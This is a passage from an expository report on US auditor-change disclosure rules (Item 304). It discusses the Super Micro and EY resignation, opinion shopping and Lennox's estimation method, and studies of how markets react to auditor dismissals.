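The committee's detailed findings are also less favourable to the company than its summary. It examined the cases of nine people who had resigned after an internal investigation of sales practices in 2017 and whom Super Micro later rehired as employees or contractors. It judged the rehiring decisions reasonable but found lapses in the related safeguards, for which it held the chief financial officer primarily responsible. Super Micro had not promptly told the audit committee or the auditor about some of the rehirings. In June 2024 it signed a consulting agreement with its former chief financial officer, one of those who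 had resigned, without telling EY beforehand. The committee saw no bad faith in this. EY, in the middle of its first audit of the company, might reasonably have seen it differently, since auditors depend on managers to volunteer such information. The committee recommended appointing a new chief financial officer, a separate compliance officer and a general counsel, and the board accepted all its recommendations.

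Super Micro appointed BDO as its new auditor on November 18, less than four weeks after EY left, and submitted a plan to Nasdaq for catching up on its late reports. Nasdaq gave it until February 25, 2025, and the company filed that day, about six months after the annual report had been due. The company announced that it did not restate any earlier accounts (Supermicro, 2025).

BDO gave an unqualified opinion on the financial statements, and the shares rose 12.2%, NBC Connecticut reported. In the same filing as the opinion, management disclosed material weaknesses in internal control. An auditor can accept a company's figures and still find its controls inadequate, because it can make up for poor controls by checking more transactions itself. A commentator quoted by CFO Dive compared the situation to leaving a house unlocked overnight and finding nothing stolen in the morning.

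So the company was right that it would not have to restate its accounts, and EY's July concern about controls was well founded. The audit could not settle whether EY could believe what the company told it, the question that made EY leave. BDO evidently decided that it could rely on management enough to finish. It had the results of the special committee's work, which EY did not wait for, and it knew that the company was about to replace its finance chief. The two firms could have reached different decisions on those facts without either being careless.

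Some investors are still suing. BLB&G's *Amended Complaint Against Charles Liang, Super Micro* (2025) seeks damages for people who bought the company's securities between November 3, 2020 and October 30, 2024. The period ends on the day the company reported EY's resignation, which suggests that the investors' lawyers believe that report revealed the truth. Their claims are allegations, and the committee's findings weigh against them.

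Another part of the committee's work came into question in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Super Micro with conspiring to break export controls. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, was a senior vice president and a director. According to Super Micro Computer's *Form 8-K* (2026), he left the board on March 20, and the company is not a defendant. In *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) told shareholders and others that Super Micro appeared to be the victim of elaborate schemes that had deceived its compliance staff.

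The special committee had reviewed eleven export transactions that EY had noted. It saw no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get round the export controls, and concluded that the company appeared to have a reasonable compliance programme. The charges are unproven and concern exports rather than accounts. If they are true, either the committee missed conduct that was already under way or the programme it approved failed to prevent it later. That would not show that EY was right about the financial statements, but it would make it harder to conclude that the 2024 investigation settled EY's doubts about the people in charge.

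*Super Micro Computer (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Surges 31%* (Prior, 2026) reports that an internal investigation had cleared the company's management by August 2026, and that the shares rose 31.3% that month, helped by strong earnings.

Auditors sometimes resign from small companies in similar terms, but Super Micro was unusually large for such a case. Intelligize mentions BorrowMoney.com, a Florida company that reported earlier in 2024 that its auditor, Barton CPA, had resigned over concerns about management's integrity related to an SEC investigation. That resignation attracted far less attention than the one at Super Micro.

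### Showing the former auditor's figures

Paragraph (b) of Item 304 can apply long after the auditor has left. If a company changes auditors after a disagreement or reportable event and then accounts for similar transactions in a way the former auditor would not have accepted, it must show the difference in its figures. This requirement is what remains of the footnote that Burton, the SEC's chief accountant, proposed in 1974.

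The duty depends on four conditions:

- The company changed auditors, and there was a disagreement or reportable event to disclose.
- A similar transaction or event took place in the fiscal year of the change or the following one.
- It was material, meaning large enough to matter to investors.
- The company accounted for it or disclosed it differently from the way the former auditor "apparently would have concluded was required".

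The invented company from the previous section deferred a $3 million profit on a returnable sale because its auditor insisted, and it changed auditors in September 2026. In December 2026 it makes another returnable sale, at a profit of $4 million. The new auditor lets it record the profit at once, and the company reports pre-tax income of $25 million for the year.

The second sale resembles the first, falls in the year of the change and makes up 16% of the year's profit. The company must therefore describe the old disagreement in its annual report and state that, under the former auditor's method, its pre-tax income for 2026 would have been $21 million. As the SEC's staff stresses in its manual, the company must do this even though it already disclosed the disagreement in September. The same would apply to another such sale in 2027, but not to one in 2028, which would fall outside the period.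 The duty also ends if a new accounting standard rules out the former auditor's method.

This comparison is in principle the strongest part of Item 304 because it gives investors a figure, while the rest of the rule gives them only a description, but the company controls most of the inputs. The company decides whether two transactions are similar, whether the second is material, and what its former auditor would "apparently" have wanted, and it doesn't have to ask the auditor. The former auditor's letter does not check these judgments, because under Item 304 it covers only the disclosures under paragraph (a). The comparison also appears outside the audited financial statements, whereas Burton's version would have been in a footnote to them.

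Paragraph (b) also does not help when the auditor objects to people rather than to an accounting method. EY said it could not trust what Super Micro was telling it, not that the company should have recorded a particular sale in a different quarter. That objection did not imply a different set of figures, so the company had nothing to recalculate.

### Notices that bypass the company

The former auditor's letter reaches investors only if the company files it. Congressman Ron Wyden pointed out this weakness in 1988. A dishonest company might also fail to report the auditor's departure at all. The SEC sought a remedy from the accountants' professional body.

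The profession adopted a rule the following year for firms in its SEC practice section, which included all the large ones. When such a firm stops being a company's auditor, it must tell the former client in writing and send a copy to the SEC's chief accountant at the same time. It must do this within five business days of determining that the relationship is over, whether or not the company has filed its Form 8-K.

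In 2003 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress had created the year before to supervise auditors, adopted this rule into its own standards. The rule still applies to firms that belonged to the old section at that time. In 2025 the PCAOB postponed replacing its older quality-control rules until December 15, 2026. The new rules keep the notice requirement as a separate auditing standard.

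The notice is useful mainly because of its timing. For Super Micro, the company's report was due on October 30 and EY's notice on October 31. If the SEC receives the auditor's notice but not the company's report, the staff know within about a day that the company has lost its auditor without telling investors. But the auditor need only state that the relationship has ended, without giving reasons or commenting on the company's account, so the notice can reveal a missing report but not a false one. To detect a false report, the SEC still depends on the former auditor's letter, though it can at least see from the public file when that letter is overdue.

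In 1995 Congress created a stronger reporting channel by adding Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The section covers illegal acts and applies whether or not the auditor leaves. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act must determine whether one has probably occurred. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor must then tell the appropriate managers and make sure the audit committee knows. In most cases the duty ends there because the company deals with the problem.

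The auditor must report its conclusions to the full board if it finds that the act materially affects the financial statements, that neither senior management nor the board has taken proper steps to remedy it, and that this failure will probably force the auditor to resign or to depart from its standard report. The deadlines are then much shorter than those in Item 304. If the board receives the report on a Monday, it must notify the SEC by Tuesday and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor has not received the copy by the end of Tuesday, it must send its own report to the SEC by Wednesday, even if it resigns.

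Section 10A therefore requires the auditor to tell the SEC what is wrong when the company will not, a legal duty that did not come out of the 1988 debate. It also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over statements in the report. Item 304 gives former auditors no such protection for their letters, which may be one reason those letters are often short.

These reporting steps remain in force largely unchanged, but they do not replace public disclosure. The SEC keeps the reports confidential, as it does its investigative records. Under the SEC's Rule 10A-1, an auditor that has sent a report must still answer the company's request for a letter under Item 304 as if it had not. Section 10A does not require a report from an auditor that distrusts its client's managers but has not identified an illegal act with a material effect on the accounts. Such an auditor can resign and explain why in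 a letter to the company, as EY did. Investors would not normally learn whether it had also sent the SEC a confidential report.

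## Hiring the next auditor and testing for opinion shopping

A company that has lost its auditor must hire another before it can file its next annual report, and it can use the search to seek a more lenient opinion. The rules give the new auditor, the old auditor, the directors and investors some opportunity to notice, but a careful company can still avoid detection without breaking a rule. Researchers have therefore looked for opinion shopping indirectly, by estimating what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to keep or replace its auditor.

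### Safeguards at the hiring step

When a company hires an auditor, paragraph (a)(2) of Item 304 requires it to name the firm and give the date. It must also disclose certain consultations with that firm during its two most recent fiscal years and the interim period before the hiring. Written advice counts if it concerned how accounting principles apply to a specific transaction, completed or proposed, or the type of audit opinion the firm might give. Oral advice on these subjects counts only if the new auditor concludes that it was an important factor in the company's decision. Any consultation about the subject of a disagreement or reportable event counts, however informal.

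The company must describe each issue and the new auditor's views on it, and file any written views it received. It must say whether it also asked the former auditor and, if so, summarise the answer. The new auditor can review the disclosure before the company files it and may write to the SEC to correct it.

The invented company from the earlier sections deferred a $3 million profit in February 2026 because its auditor insisted. Suppose it asked a rival firm in August whether it could record such profits immediately, then hired that firm in September. It would have to publish the rival's answer, even if the rival had only made a remark over the phone. If it had also consulted the old auditor, it would have to publish that auditor's view too.

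Companies usually deny any such consultation in one sentence. A blog run by PLI, a legal-education organisation, reproduces a typical report from 2008. The company had replaced KPMG with PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) and stated that it had not consulted PwC on any of the matters in paragraph (a)(2).

The new auditor also has to question the old one before accepting the job. The PCAOB's *AS 2610* governs these conversations for public companies. Because auditors owe their clients confidentiality, the company must first give the old auditor permission to speak. Sawyer Assurance (2019), an accounting practitioner's blog, lists the usual topics, including management's integrity and any disagreements over accounting policies or audit procedures. An old auditor that can't answer fully, perhaps because of a lawsuit, must say that its response is limited. The profession's Auditing Standards Board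 (ASB, 2021), which sets standards for audits of private companies, proposed adding an explicit question about suspected fraud and lawbreaking.

The new accountants in the *Wade* case skipped this step, and regulators now punish lesser failures of communication. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Marcum Asia $100,000 for Not Communicating Properly*, Marcum Asia had been auditing Gridsum, a Beijing software company, and gave its draft working papers to the successor without agreeing how the successor could use them. AS 2610 only requires the new auditor to ask, however. The new auditor can hear a full account of a dispute, side with the company and accept the work, and investors never see the conversation.

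The professional standard on second opinions, issued in 1986 as SAS 50 and now the PCAOB's AS 6105, binds accounting firms rather than companies. A firm must consult the company's current auditor before it gives a written report on the accounting for a specific transaction, or oral advice that the company will rely on to decide how to account for it. If Broadview had taken its disputed fee to four other firms under this standard, its own auditor should have heard from each firm that advised it. The standard does not cover advice that a firm gives its own audit client, so a company can avoid this consultation by hiring a firm as its auditor before asking for its opinion.

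The last safeguard is the audit committee, which appoints a listed company's auditor. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014) point out in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* that managers can still get the auditor they want if the company appoints committee members who readily support management's preferences.

### Shopping within the rules

Suppose a company plans to make large sales with a right of return and wants to record the profits at once. Its finance chief knows the current auditor is strict about returns, so he never raises the question. Instead, he reads other companies' published accounts and finds an accounting firm whose clients often record such profits early. He invites that firm to bid for the audit and discusses only staffing and price. The bid is 20% below the current fee, and the audit committee approves the change.

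This company has no disagreement or reportable event to disclose, because its auditor never had occasion to object. It has not consulted the new firm about a transaction or received a second opinion from anyone. When the new auditor asks the old one about disputes, the old one truthfully says there were none. The committee has a sound reason for its decision. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018) mention this route in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, noting that managers can judge a firm's flexibility from its record with other clients.

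A less careful company might ask the new firm directly and not disclose the conversation. DeFond and colleagues think the consultation rule is hard to enforce because the company and its new auditor both have reasons not to report it. The former auditor's letter is little help, because the former auditor would rarely know what the company had discussed with a rival.

Some methods involve no change of auditor at all, so Item 304 does not apply. A company can keep an auditor because it is lenient. It can also press its accounting firm to replace the partner in charge, or move its audit to another office of the same firm. Enron's managers pressed Arthur Andersen to take Carl Bass, a technical specialist who had questioned some of Enron's accounting, off the account, as Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016) recall in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*

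### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Early American studies tested for opinion shopping by comparing the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. They found that new auditors were generally no more favourable, and some researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, argues that this is the wrong comparison, because a company choosing an auditor cares about the opinion each firm would give on this year's accounts. Last year's opinion is a poor guide to what the old auditor would have said this year.

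Suppose 100 companies change auditors, and 20 of them had unfavourable opinions last year. Business has since got worse, and the old auditors would now have given 40 unfavourable opinions. The new auditors give 25, so the companies avoided 15 by switching. A before-and-after comparison misses this benefit because it shows only a rise from 20 to 25.

The comparison also leaves out companies that keep their auditors, although some may be staying to get a better opinion. And it mixes companies that shop for opinions with a larger number that change auditors for other reasons, which can hide the shoppers' gains.

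### Estimating the opinion a company did not get

Lennox estimates two opinions for every company this year, one if it keeps its auditor and one if it switches, because each company receives only one of them. He then checks whether companies tend to choose the option with the better estimated opinion.

He starts by modelling how auditors report. For company $i$ in year $t$, let $M_{it}$ equal 1 if the opinion is unfavourable and 0 if it is not. Let $D_{it}$ equal 1 if the company dismissed its auditor and hired a new one, and 0 if it kept its auditor. $X_{it}$ stands for a set of facts about the company, such as its profitability, debt, size and growth. The model is

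$$\Pr(M_{it}=1)=\Phi(\gamma_0+\gamma_1M_{i,t-1}+\gamma_2X_{it}+\gamma_3D_{it}+\gamma_4D_{it}M_{i,t-1}+\gamma_5D_{it}X_{it})$$

This is a probit model, in which $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the score in brackets into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms without $D_{it}$ describe how auditors treat clients that stay with them. The coefficients $\gamma_3$, $\gamma_4$ and $\gamma_5$ measure how new auditors differ. If all three were zero, new and old auditors would report alike and a company would have nothing to gain by shopping.

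The second step uses the fitted model to predict each company's probability of an unfavourable opinion in two cases. Setting $D_{it}$ to 1 gives $p_1$, the probability if the company switches auditors, and setting it to 0, with everything else unchanged, gives $p_0$, the probability if it stays.

The third step tests whether the gap between the two predictions helps to explain what companies did:

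$$\Pr(D_{it}=1)=\Phi(\theta_0+\theta_1(p_0-p_1)+\theta_2Z_{it})$$

$Z_{it}$ stands for other influences on the decision, including the company's size, its financial health and whether it is growing or shrinking fast. A positive $\theta_1$ means companies are more likely to dismiss their auditor when a new one would probably treat them better. Several later studies subtract $p_0$ from $p_1$ instead, so a negative coefficient indicates shopping in those studies.

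Suppose a company's risk of an unfavourable opinion is $p_1=0.25$ if it switches auditors and $p_0=0.40$ if it stays. Switching would cut the risk by 15 percentage points, so switching fits opinion shopping and staying doesn't. If the two numbers were reversed, staying would fit opinion shopping, a rule that Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) state outright in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*.

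Lennox estimated $\theta_1$ at about 1.77 in his American data. The gap of 0.15 therefore adds 1.77 × 0.15, or about 0.27, to the company's score. If the company's chance of dismissing its auditor would otherwise be 4.3%, the sample average, it rises to about 7.3%. That is a large relative increase, but more than nine in ten such companies would still keep their auditor.

### What the method has found

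Lennox first applied the method in 2000, to British companies' audit reports from 1988 to 1994. He found that the companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to keep or change their auditors. But British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors, so the result might not have held in the United States, where Item 304 makes it harder to hide a dispute.

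His 2002 study tested this on American companies from 1996 to 1998. It compared 828 dismissals with 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor, and excluded resignations because the auditor makes that decision. About 7% of the opinions were unfavourable, most of them going-concern opinions. New auditors were harsher than old ones towards companies that had received a clean opinion the year before, but more lenient towards those that had received an unfavourable one, so the second group had the most to gain from switching.

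Lennox classed 142 of the dismissals, or 17%, as opinion shopping. On average, those companies cut their risk of an unfavourable opinion by 18 percentage points, while the other companies that dismissed their auditors raised theirs by nearly 2. The 17% may overstate opinion shopping because it counts every dismissal for which $p_1$ was lower than $p_0$, even if the company only wanted a lower fee and happened to get better odds.

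The timing of the dismissals supports his interpretation. The typical shopper dismissed its auditor 28 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 85 days for other companies. A company that waits has a better idea of what its current auditor will say, leaves the new firm less time to find problems, and may have spent the extra weeks looking for a compliant replacement.

The same data give some idea of what audit committees did before Sarbanes-Oxley put them in charge. Committees approved 38% of the dismissals that Lennox classed as shopping and 65% of the others. A missing approval could mean that the committee took no part, but committees met about as often in both groups, so he concluded that many had objected. The companies dismissed their auditors anyway, and independent members were more likely to leave committees that disapproved. The data can't show how often a committee's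 objection prevented a dismissal, because companies report the committee's view only when the auditor leaves.

Evidence from after 2002 conflicts. Choi and colleagues examined more than 30,000 company-years from 2004 onwards and again found that companies tended to change auditors when doing so lowered their predicted risk of a going-concern opinion. They classed 1,004 of 2,524 auditor changes as opinion shopping. In only 83 of those 1,004 did the company go from a going-concern opinion to a clean one, though that rate was much higher than among the other changes (16 of 1,520).

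Newton and colleagues, by contrast, found no shopping over going-concern opinions after Sarbanes-Oxley, although they did find it in earlier years. Their sample probably explains the difference. It included only companies whose previous auditor was one of the Big 4 accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), and fewer than 1% of them had going-concern opinions. Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024), in *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*, studied distressed companies with auditors of every size between 2004 and 2015 and found shopping, which was more common among companies that moved to a firm outside the Big 4.

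The highest estimate comes from a later study by Choi and the same co-authors, covering 11,628 company-years at distressed American companies. According to the American Accounting Association's press release *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), 57% of the companies shopped for opinions. Only 16% of the shoppers received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others. Shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, just after the PCAOB began work, and then returned to its earlier level.

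The 57% includes companies that stayed with their auditor when staying was less likely to bring a going-concern opinion, so it does not mean that most distressed companies went looking for a new auditor. Every company must either stay or switch, and many will make the favourable choice without thinking about the opinion. The gap between 16% and 28% also arises partly because the method defines shoppers as companies whose choice goes with fewer going-concern opinions.

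### Shopping for other kinds of approval

Companies may care more about the separate opinion on their internal controls. Investors can often see financial distress coming, but they have few other ways to learn of weak controls. Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's method to these opinions in a sample of 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011, which included 322 dismissals. Companies tended to make the choice that lowered their risk of an adverse opinion. The pattern was strongest in cities where accounting firms competed closely, and among companies that dismissed their auditor in the second half of the year. It was weaker among companies that moved from one Big 4 firm to another.

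In an audit of internal controls, the auditor must judge whether a problem is a significant deficiency or a material weakness, so a company can look for an auditor who will choose the less serious classification. The number of material weaknesses that companies reported fell from 629 in the first year of these audits to 141 in 2011. Newton and colleagues found no increase in opinion shopping over the period, so shopping probably doesn't explain the fall.

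All of these studies examine the auditor's opinion, whereas the SEC's definition of opinion shopping concerns the accounting itself. DeFond and colleagues came closer by studying changes in accounting estimates, such as how long a machine will last or how many customers will return a product. Estimates leave room for honest disagreement. In 2005, for example, PwC resigned as Sonic Wall's auditor in a dispute over how much the company should set aside for returned goods.

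The researchers followed 1,528 companies for up to three years before and after a change of auditor and read the footnotes explaining each change in an accounting estimate. They focused on changes that raised profits and came from the company's own judgement, rather than from an outsider such as a court or tax authority. These appeared in 2% of company-years before the switch and were about 2.5 percentage points more common afterwards, after allowing for differences in size, profitability and other factors. The number involving the timing of revenue rose from 1 to 25. Changes that lowered profits or followed an outsider's decision did not become more common, which makes it less likely that the increase simply reflected changes in the companies' businesses.

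The researchers also compared these changes with what the companies had reported on Form 8-K. Companies that had reported a disagreement with the old auditor were more likely to make profit-raising changes after the switch, as were those that switched in the last quarter of the year. A reported consultation with the new auditor made no difference, as one would expect if the companies with the most to hide avoid consultations or don't report them.

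### When the old auditor is wrong

A company may switch auditors because its current one is too pessimistic. For example, it may know that a large order is about to arrive but be unable to convince its auditor, who plans to issue a going-concern opinion. If the company finds a firm that understands its business better, investors get a more accurate opinion. Accountants call this the informational explanation of switching and trace it to a 1991 theory by Ronald Dye.

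Lennox's method can't distinguish this company from one that wants to hide its problems. Both might have $p_1=0.25$ and $p_0=0.40$, and both would switch. Their later accounts are better evidence of the difference. If the old auditor was too harsh, the company's later accounts should be at least as reliable as other companies'. If the new auditor is too lenient, it will probably accept other errors, and the company may later have to correct its accounts.

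Choi and colleagues add a test based on fees, because a company might pay an auditor extra for giving way but has little reason to do so for an honest difference of view. They also measure the part of a company's profit that neither its cash flow nor the normal pattern in its industry explains, since a large unexplained amount can be a sign of manipulation.

| What the company changed | What happened afterwards | Explanation it favours |
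|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm, US (Choi and colleagues) | More unexplained profit or loss, more restatements, and fees about 6% higher than after other switches | New auditor too soft |
| Accounting firm, distressed US companies (American Accounting Association) | More misstatements among shoppers that switched, but not among those that stayed | New auditor too soft |
| Accounting firm, followed by a profit-raising estimate, US (DeFond and colleagues) | More restatements that lowered earlier profits | New auditor too soft |
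| Partner within the same firm, China (Chen and colleagues) | Lower earnings quality | New partner too soft |

The bankruptcies in the distressed sample also suggest that the shoppers were not mostly escaping needless warnings. Among the 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, with no warning, compared with 19% of the others.

The best evidence for the informational explanation comes from companies that moved their audit between offices of one accounting firm. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) studied American companies from 2000 to 2017 and found that companies avoided going-concern opinions this way, but mainly those with a low risk of bankruptcy. The companies that succeeded tended to choose offices that rarely issued going-concern opinions to companies that then survived. They later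 reported higher-quality earnings than companies whose attempts had failed. This is what one would expect if the old office had been too harsh.

The Chinese study also looked at changes of partner within one accounting firm, using 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012, and came to the opposite conclusion. Chinese partners sign their audit reports, so these changes are visible. Companies that obtained better opinions tended to get partners with a record of giving clean ones. Companies succeeded more often if they were important clients, and less often if the accounting firm was a partnership rather than a corporation.

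Differences in the consequences of a wrong opinion may explain why the two studies differ. Auditors in China faced a relatively low risk of lawsuits, and their firms had weak controls over individual partners. An American firm that moves a client to a more lenient office still bears the legal risk and the damage to its reputation. If that is right, a change of partner or office is more worrying where a wrong opinion carries little risk for auditors.

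Some companies switch auditors because they want a better one. Newton and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies with adverse opinions on their internal controls were more likely than others to dismiss their auditor, and also more likely to choose a better one. They generally accept this finding, but it describes the average company, and some companies could still be shopping for a favorable opinion.

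### What the method cannot observe

The method estimates $p_1$ from companies that chose to switch, and they may differ from those that stayed in ways the data do not record. If companies that expect to recover are more likely to change auditors, their new auditors will give fewer unfavourable opinions because the companies are healthier, and the model will overstate the auditors' leniency. Researchers can control for debt, profits and size, but not for private information, such as what a finance chief knows about next year's orders.

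The data do not record conversations between companies and prospective auditors, so a company that approached five firms, as Broadview nearly did, looks the same as one that approached a single firm and liked its price. A new auditor may also accept doubtful figures without giving in to the client. DeFond and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate auditors who knowingly let a client mislead investors from auditors who didn't yet know the business well enough to object. Only the latter might do better with more time.

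The method also cannot detect the problem Rietberg thought was larger, auditors giving in to keep a client. In the data, such a client looks like a company that never had a dispute with its auditor.

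## Measuring whether the disclosures inform or deter

Tests for opinion shopping estimate what companies gain by changing auditors, but they do not show whether the disclosure rule is useful. The rule could tell investors something they did not know, or it could discourage companies from dismissing an auditor that objects. Some evidence supports the first effect, though the filings omit a great deal. The second is harder to measure because a dispute does not appear in these filings if the company keeps its auditor.

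### How often companies report a disagreement

The study that found disagreements before 14% of auditor changes dates from the early 1980s. More recently, *Auditor-Client Disagreements, Auditor Resignations, And Audit Fees Charged By Successor Auditors* (Lei, Zhou and Wang, 2020) identified 1,761 cases with a disagreement, or about 126 a year, in a database of auditor changes from 2003 to 2016. More than 1,300 public companies changed auditors in 2006, according to the Advisory Committee on the Auditing Profession, a panel that reported to the US Treasury in 2008. If that year was typical, roughly one change in ten came with a reported disagreement.

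This estimate is rough because the number of changes varies from year to year and the database may use "disagreement" more loosely or more strictly than Item 304 does. Reportable events are even harder to count because a company with none doesn't have to say so.

The total number of auditor changes is also a poor measure, because many of them have nothing to do with the company's opinion of its auditor. The PCAOB's *Data Points* reports that between 8% and 13% of companies changed auditors each year from 2005 to 2024, with an average of 11%. Mergers between accounting firms increase these counts. According to Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup*, the accounting firm CBIZ gained 168 SEC-registered companies as clients in 2025, and 152 of them came from Marcum, a firm it had combined with. Another 63 moved from Moss Adams to Baker Tilly through a similar merger. In a year with large mergers,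 the proportion of changes with a reported disagreement will fall even if companies and auditors disagree as much as before.

### The reasons companies give

Most companies do not say why they changed auditors, and Item 304 does not require them to. The research firm Glass Lewis counted more than 1,400 companies that changed auditors in 2005. Nearly three-quarters of the changes came with no explanation, according to Accounting Today's *Glass Lewis Makes Case for Upping Auditor-Swap Disclosures*. The most common stated reason was a change of management, at 6.3%, followed by the requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act at 4% and fees at 3.2%. Companies leaving a Big 4 firm were the least likely to give a reason. For 2006, Glass Lewis found that about 70% gave no reason, a figure the Treasury's committee used.

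Companies that had changed auditors since January 2003 answered more freely in a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress. In response to *Q8. Which of the following reasons explain why you changed auditors?*, an estimated 40% said they had wanted a better working relationship with their auditor. Among large companies the figure was 67%, but the sample was small, and the true figure could be between 50% and 81%.

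The GAO questionnaire offered ten specific reasons for changing auditors, including lower fees and greater industry expertise, but a disagreement about accounting was not among them. A company that had dismissed its auditor over how to account for a sale would have had to choose "better working relationship" or write its own answer under "other". A better working relationship might mean a partner who returns calls or one who objects less often.

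The reasons that companies volunteer are also a biased sample. *Voluntary disclosure of reasons for auditor changes and the capital market reaction* (Hossain, Mitra and Rezaee, 2014) found that managers were more likely to give a reason when it was a harmless business one. If investors know this, they should be somewhat suspicious of a company that gives none. But so many companies give no reason that silence can only be weak evidence of a problem at any one of them.

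Even the compulsory parts of the report tend to be uninformative. *Is There Transparency In Auditor Change Disclosures?*, a study of companies' compliance with Item 304, describes standard wording and a box-ticking approach. Several of the auditor changes in the study followed going-concern doubts or serious control problems, and many companies were less than frank about these.

### How share prices react

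Researchers usually test whether a filing contains news with an event study, which compares a company's share price around the announcement with the price one would have expected from the movement of the whole market. The difference on a given day is the abnormal return:

$$AR_{it}=R_{it}-(\alpha_i+\beta_iR_{mt})$$

$R_{it}$ is the return on company $i$'s shares on day $t$, and $R_{mt}$ is the market's return. The researcher uses data from an earlier period to estimate $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, which describe how the shares normally move with the market. If a share has an $\alpha_i$ of zero and a $\beta_i$ of 1.2, and the market rises 1% on the day of the filing, the share should rise 1.2%. If the share falls 2% instead, its abnormal return is −3.2%. Averaging over many companies removes much of the effect of unrelated news.

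Smith and Nichols (1982), in *A market test of investor reaction to disagreements*, applied this approach to companies that reported a disagreement when they changed auditors. Earlier research had been inconclusive, but they found a statistically significant negative reaction in the week of the filing. Companies had 15 days to file at the time, so some investors may have heard the news before the filing week, in which case that week's reaction would understate the full effect.

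Lei and colleagues cite three later studies, published between 1989 and 2005, that also found significant negative reactions to auditor changes or disagreements, and three more that found them for resignations. A resignation is plainly bad news, since the auditor is giving up a fee. "Significant" here means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and a significant reaction can still be much smaller than the fall at Super Micro.

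These results are good evidence that investors read the reports and care about them. They are weaker evidence that the reports are complete, because an event study of disclosed disagreements does not cover those that companies left out.

### What the date of a dismissal reveals

Burks and Stevens (2021), in *Opaque Auditor Dismissal Disclosures*, tested for such omissions by comparing what companies wrote about a dismissal with its timing. They excluded resignations because these already give a clear warning, whereas companies label the great majority of auditor changes as dismissals, which could mean almost anything.

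*Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* (Roddel, 2021), a summary from Burks's university, describes a study of about 1,400 auditor dismissals. The disagreements and other auditor concerns that companies disclosed did not help to predict whether they would later restate their accounts, but the date of the dismissal did. Companies that dismissed their auditor in the third or fourth quarter of the financial year, or during the audit work after year-end, were roughly 40% more likely to restate, which would raise a 10% chance to about 14%. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, also found more material weaknesses and delistings after late dismissals than after those made soon after the annual report.

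The researchers explain that companies nearly always engage their auditor early in the year. A company that dismisses that auditor in October has changed its mind within months, and a dispute over the accounts is an obvious possible cause. But companies that dismissed their auditors late in the year were no more likely to disclose a dispute than those that did so early.

Restatements may follow auditor changes because a new auditor finds the old one's mistakes. The PCAOB figures partly fit this explanation. Among companies with the most serious kind of restatement, in which a company announces that investors should no longer rely on its past accounts, 29% changed auditors, compared with 11% of companies generally. Companies could also be dismissing auditors that had missed the errors. Neither explanation accounts for the gap between early and late dismissals, since a new auditor comes in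 after either one.

*Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* divided auditor changes from 2003 to 2014 slightly differently, counting a change as planned if it came between the audit report and the shareholders' meeting and as abrupt otherwise. The abrupt changes were more closely related to signs of risk at the company. They were also more likely to be resignations, so timing may partly reflect the auditor's decision to leave. Burks and Stevens's result does not have that problem, because all of their cases were dismissals.

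Roddel summarizes the written disclosures as useless for predicting restatements, which seems fair for dismissals, but they may still have other uses. Item 304 covers disagreements that the auditor won. If the company corrected its figures before publishing them, there should be nothing left to restate, but investors can still learn from the disclosure what management tried to do. These disclosures are also so rare that any link with later restatements is hard to detect. Burks attributes their lack of predictive power to companies disclosing auditors' concerns so seldom and so inconsistently.

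### Whether the prospect of disclosure deters companies

Siew Hong Teoh analysed the connection between dismissal threats, market reactions and auditor independence in a theoretical paper of 1992. A much simpler calculation shows why the market's reaction matters. Suppose a company expects an unfavourable opinion from its present auditor that would reduce its market value by $L$. A new auditor would give a clean opinion with probability $q$. Changing auditors costs $K$ in fees and disruption, and the news of the change reduces the company's value by $D$. Dismissing the auditor pays if

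$$qL>K+D$$

If $L$ is $10 million, $q$ is one half and $K$ is $1 million, the company gains by dismissing its auditor unless the news costs it more than $4 million. The auditor can make the same calculation. If $D$ is large, the auditor knows that the company would lose by carrying out a threat of dismissal, so it can hold its position more safely.

The size of $D$ depends on what investors can learn from the filing. Suppose ten companies change auditors, and one of them is shopping for an opinion and is worth $20 million less than it appears. If all ten reports read alike, investors will take about $2 million off the value of each company. The shopper will still be overvalued by about $18 million, and the other nine will be undervalued by about $2 million each. If the shopper's report describes the disagreement truthfully, the shopper loses the whole $20 million and the others lose nothing,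 so it does better to keep its auditor. In this example, the rule deters opinion shopping only if companies obey it or the former auditor's letter exposes those that do not.

An obvious place to look for such an effect is 1974, when the SEC began requiring companies to report the loss of an auditor. David Smith, who also co-wrote the 1982 event study, examined that change in *An Investigation of Securities and Exchange Commission Regulation of Auditor Change Disclosures* (1988). But comparing the years before and after 1974 is difficult because the release changed both what companies had to report and why they might dismiss an auditor. The number of reported disagreements could have risen while actual disagreements fell.

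Studies of companies that report disagreements provide indirect evidence. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, DeFond and Jiambalvo found in 1993 that companies that disagreed with their auditors were more likely than others to manipulate their earnings. Disputes typically began when the auditor objected to a controversial accounting method that management was using or wanted to use. So the rule identifies some companies that investors ought to worry about. But it did not deter all of them, since these companies went ahead and lost their auditors anyway.

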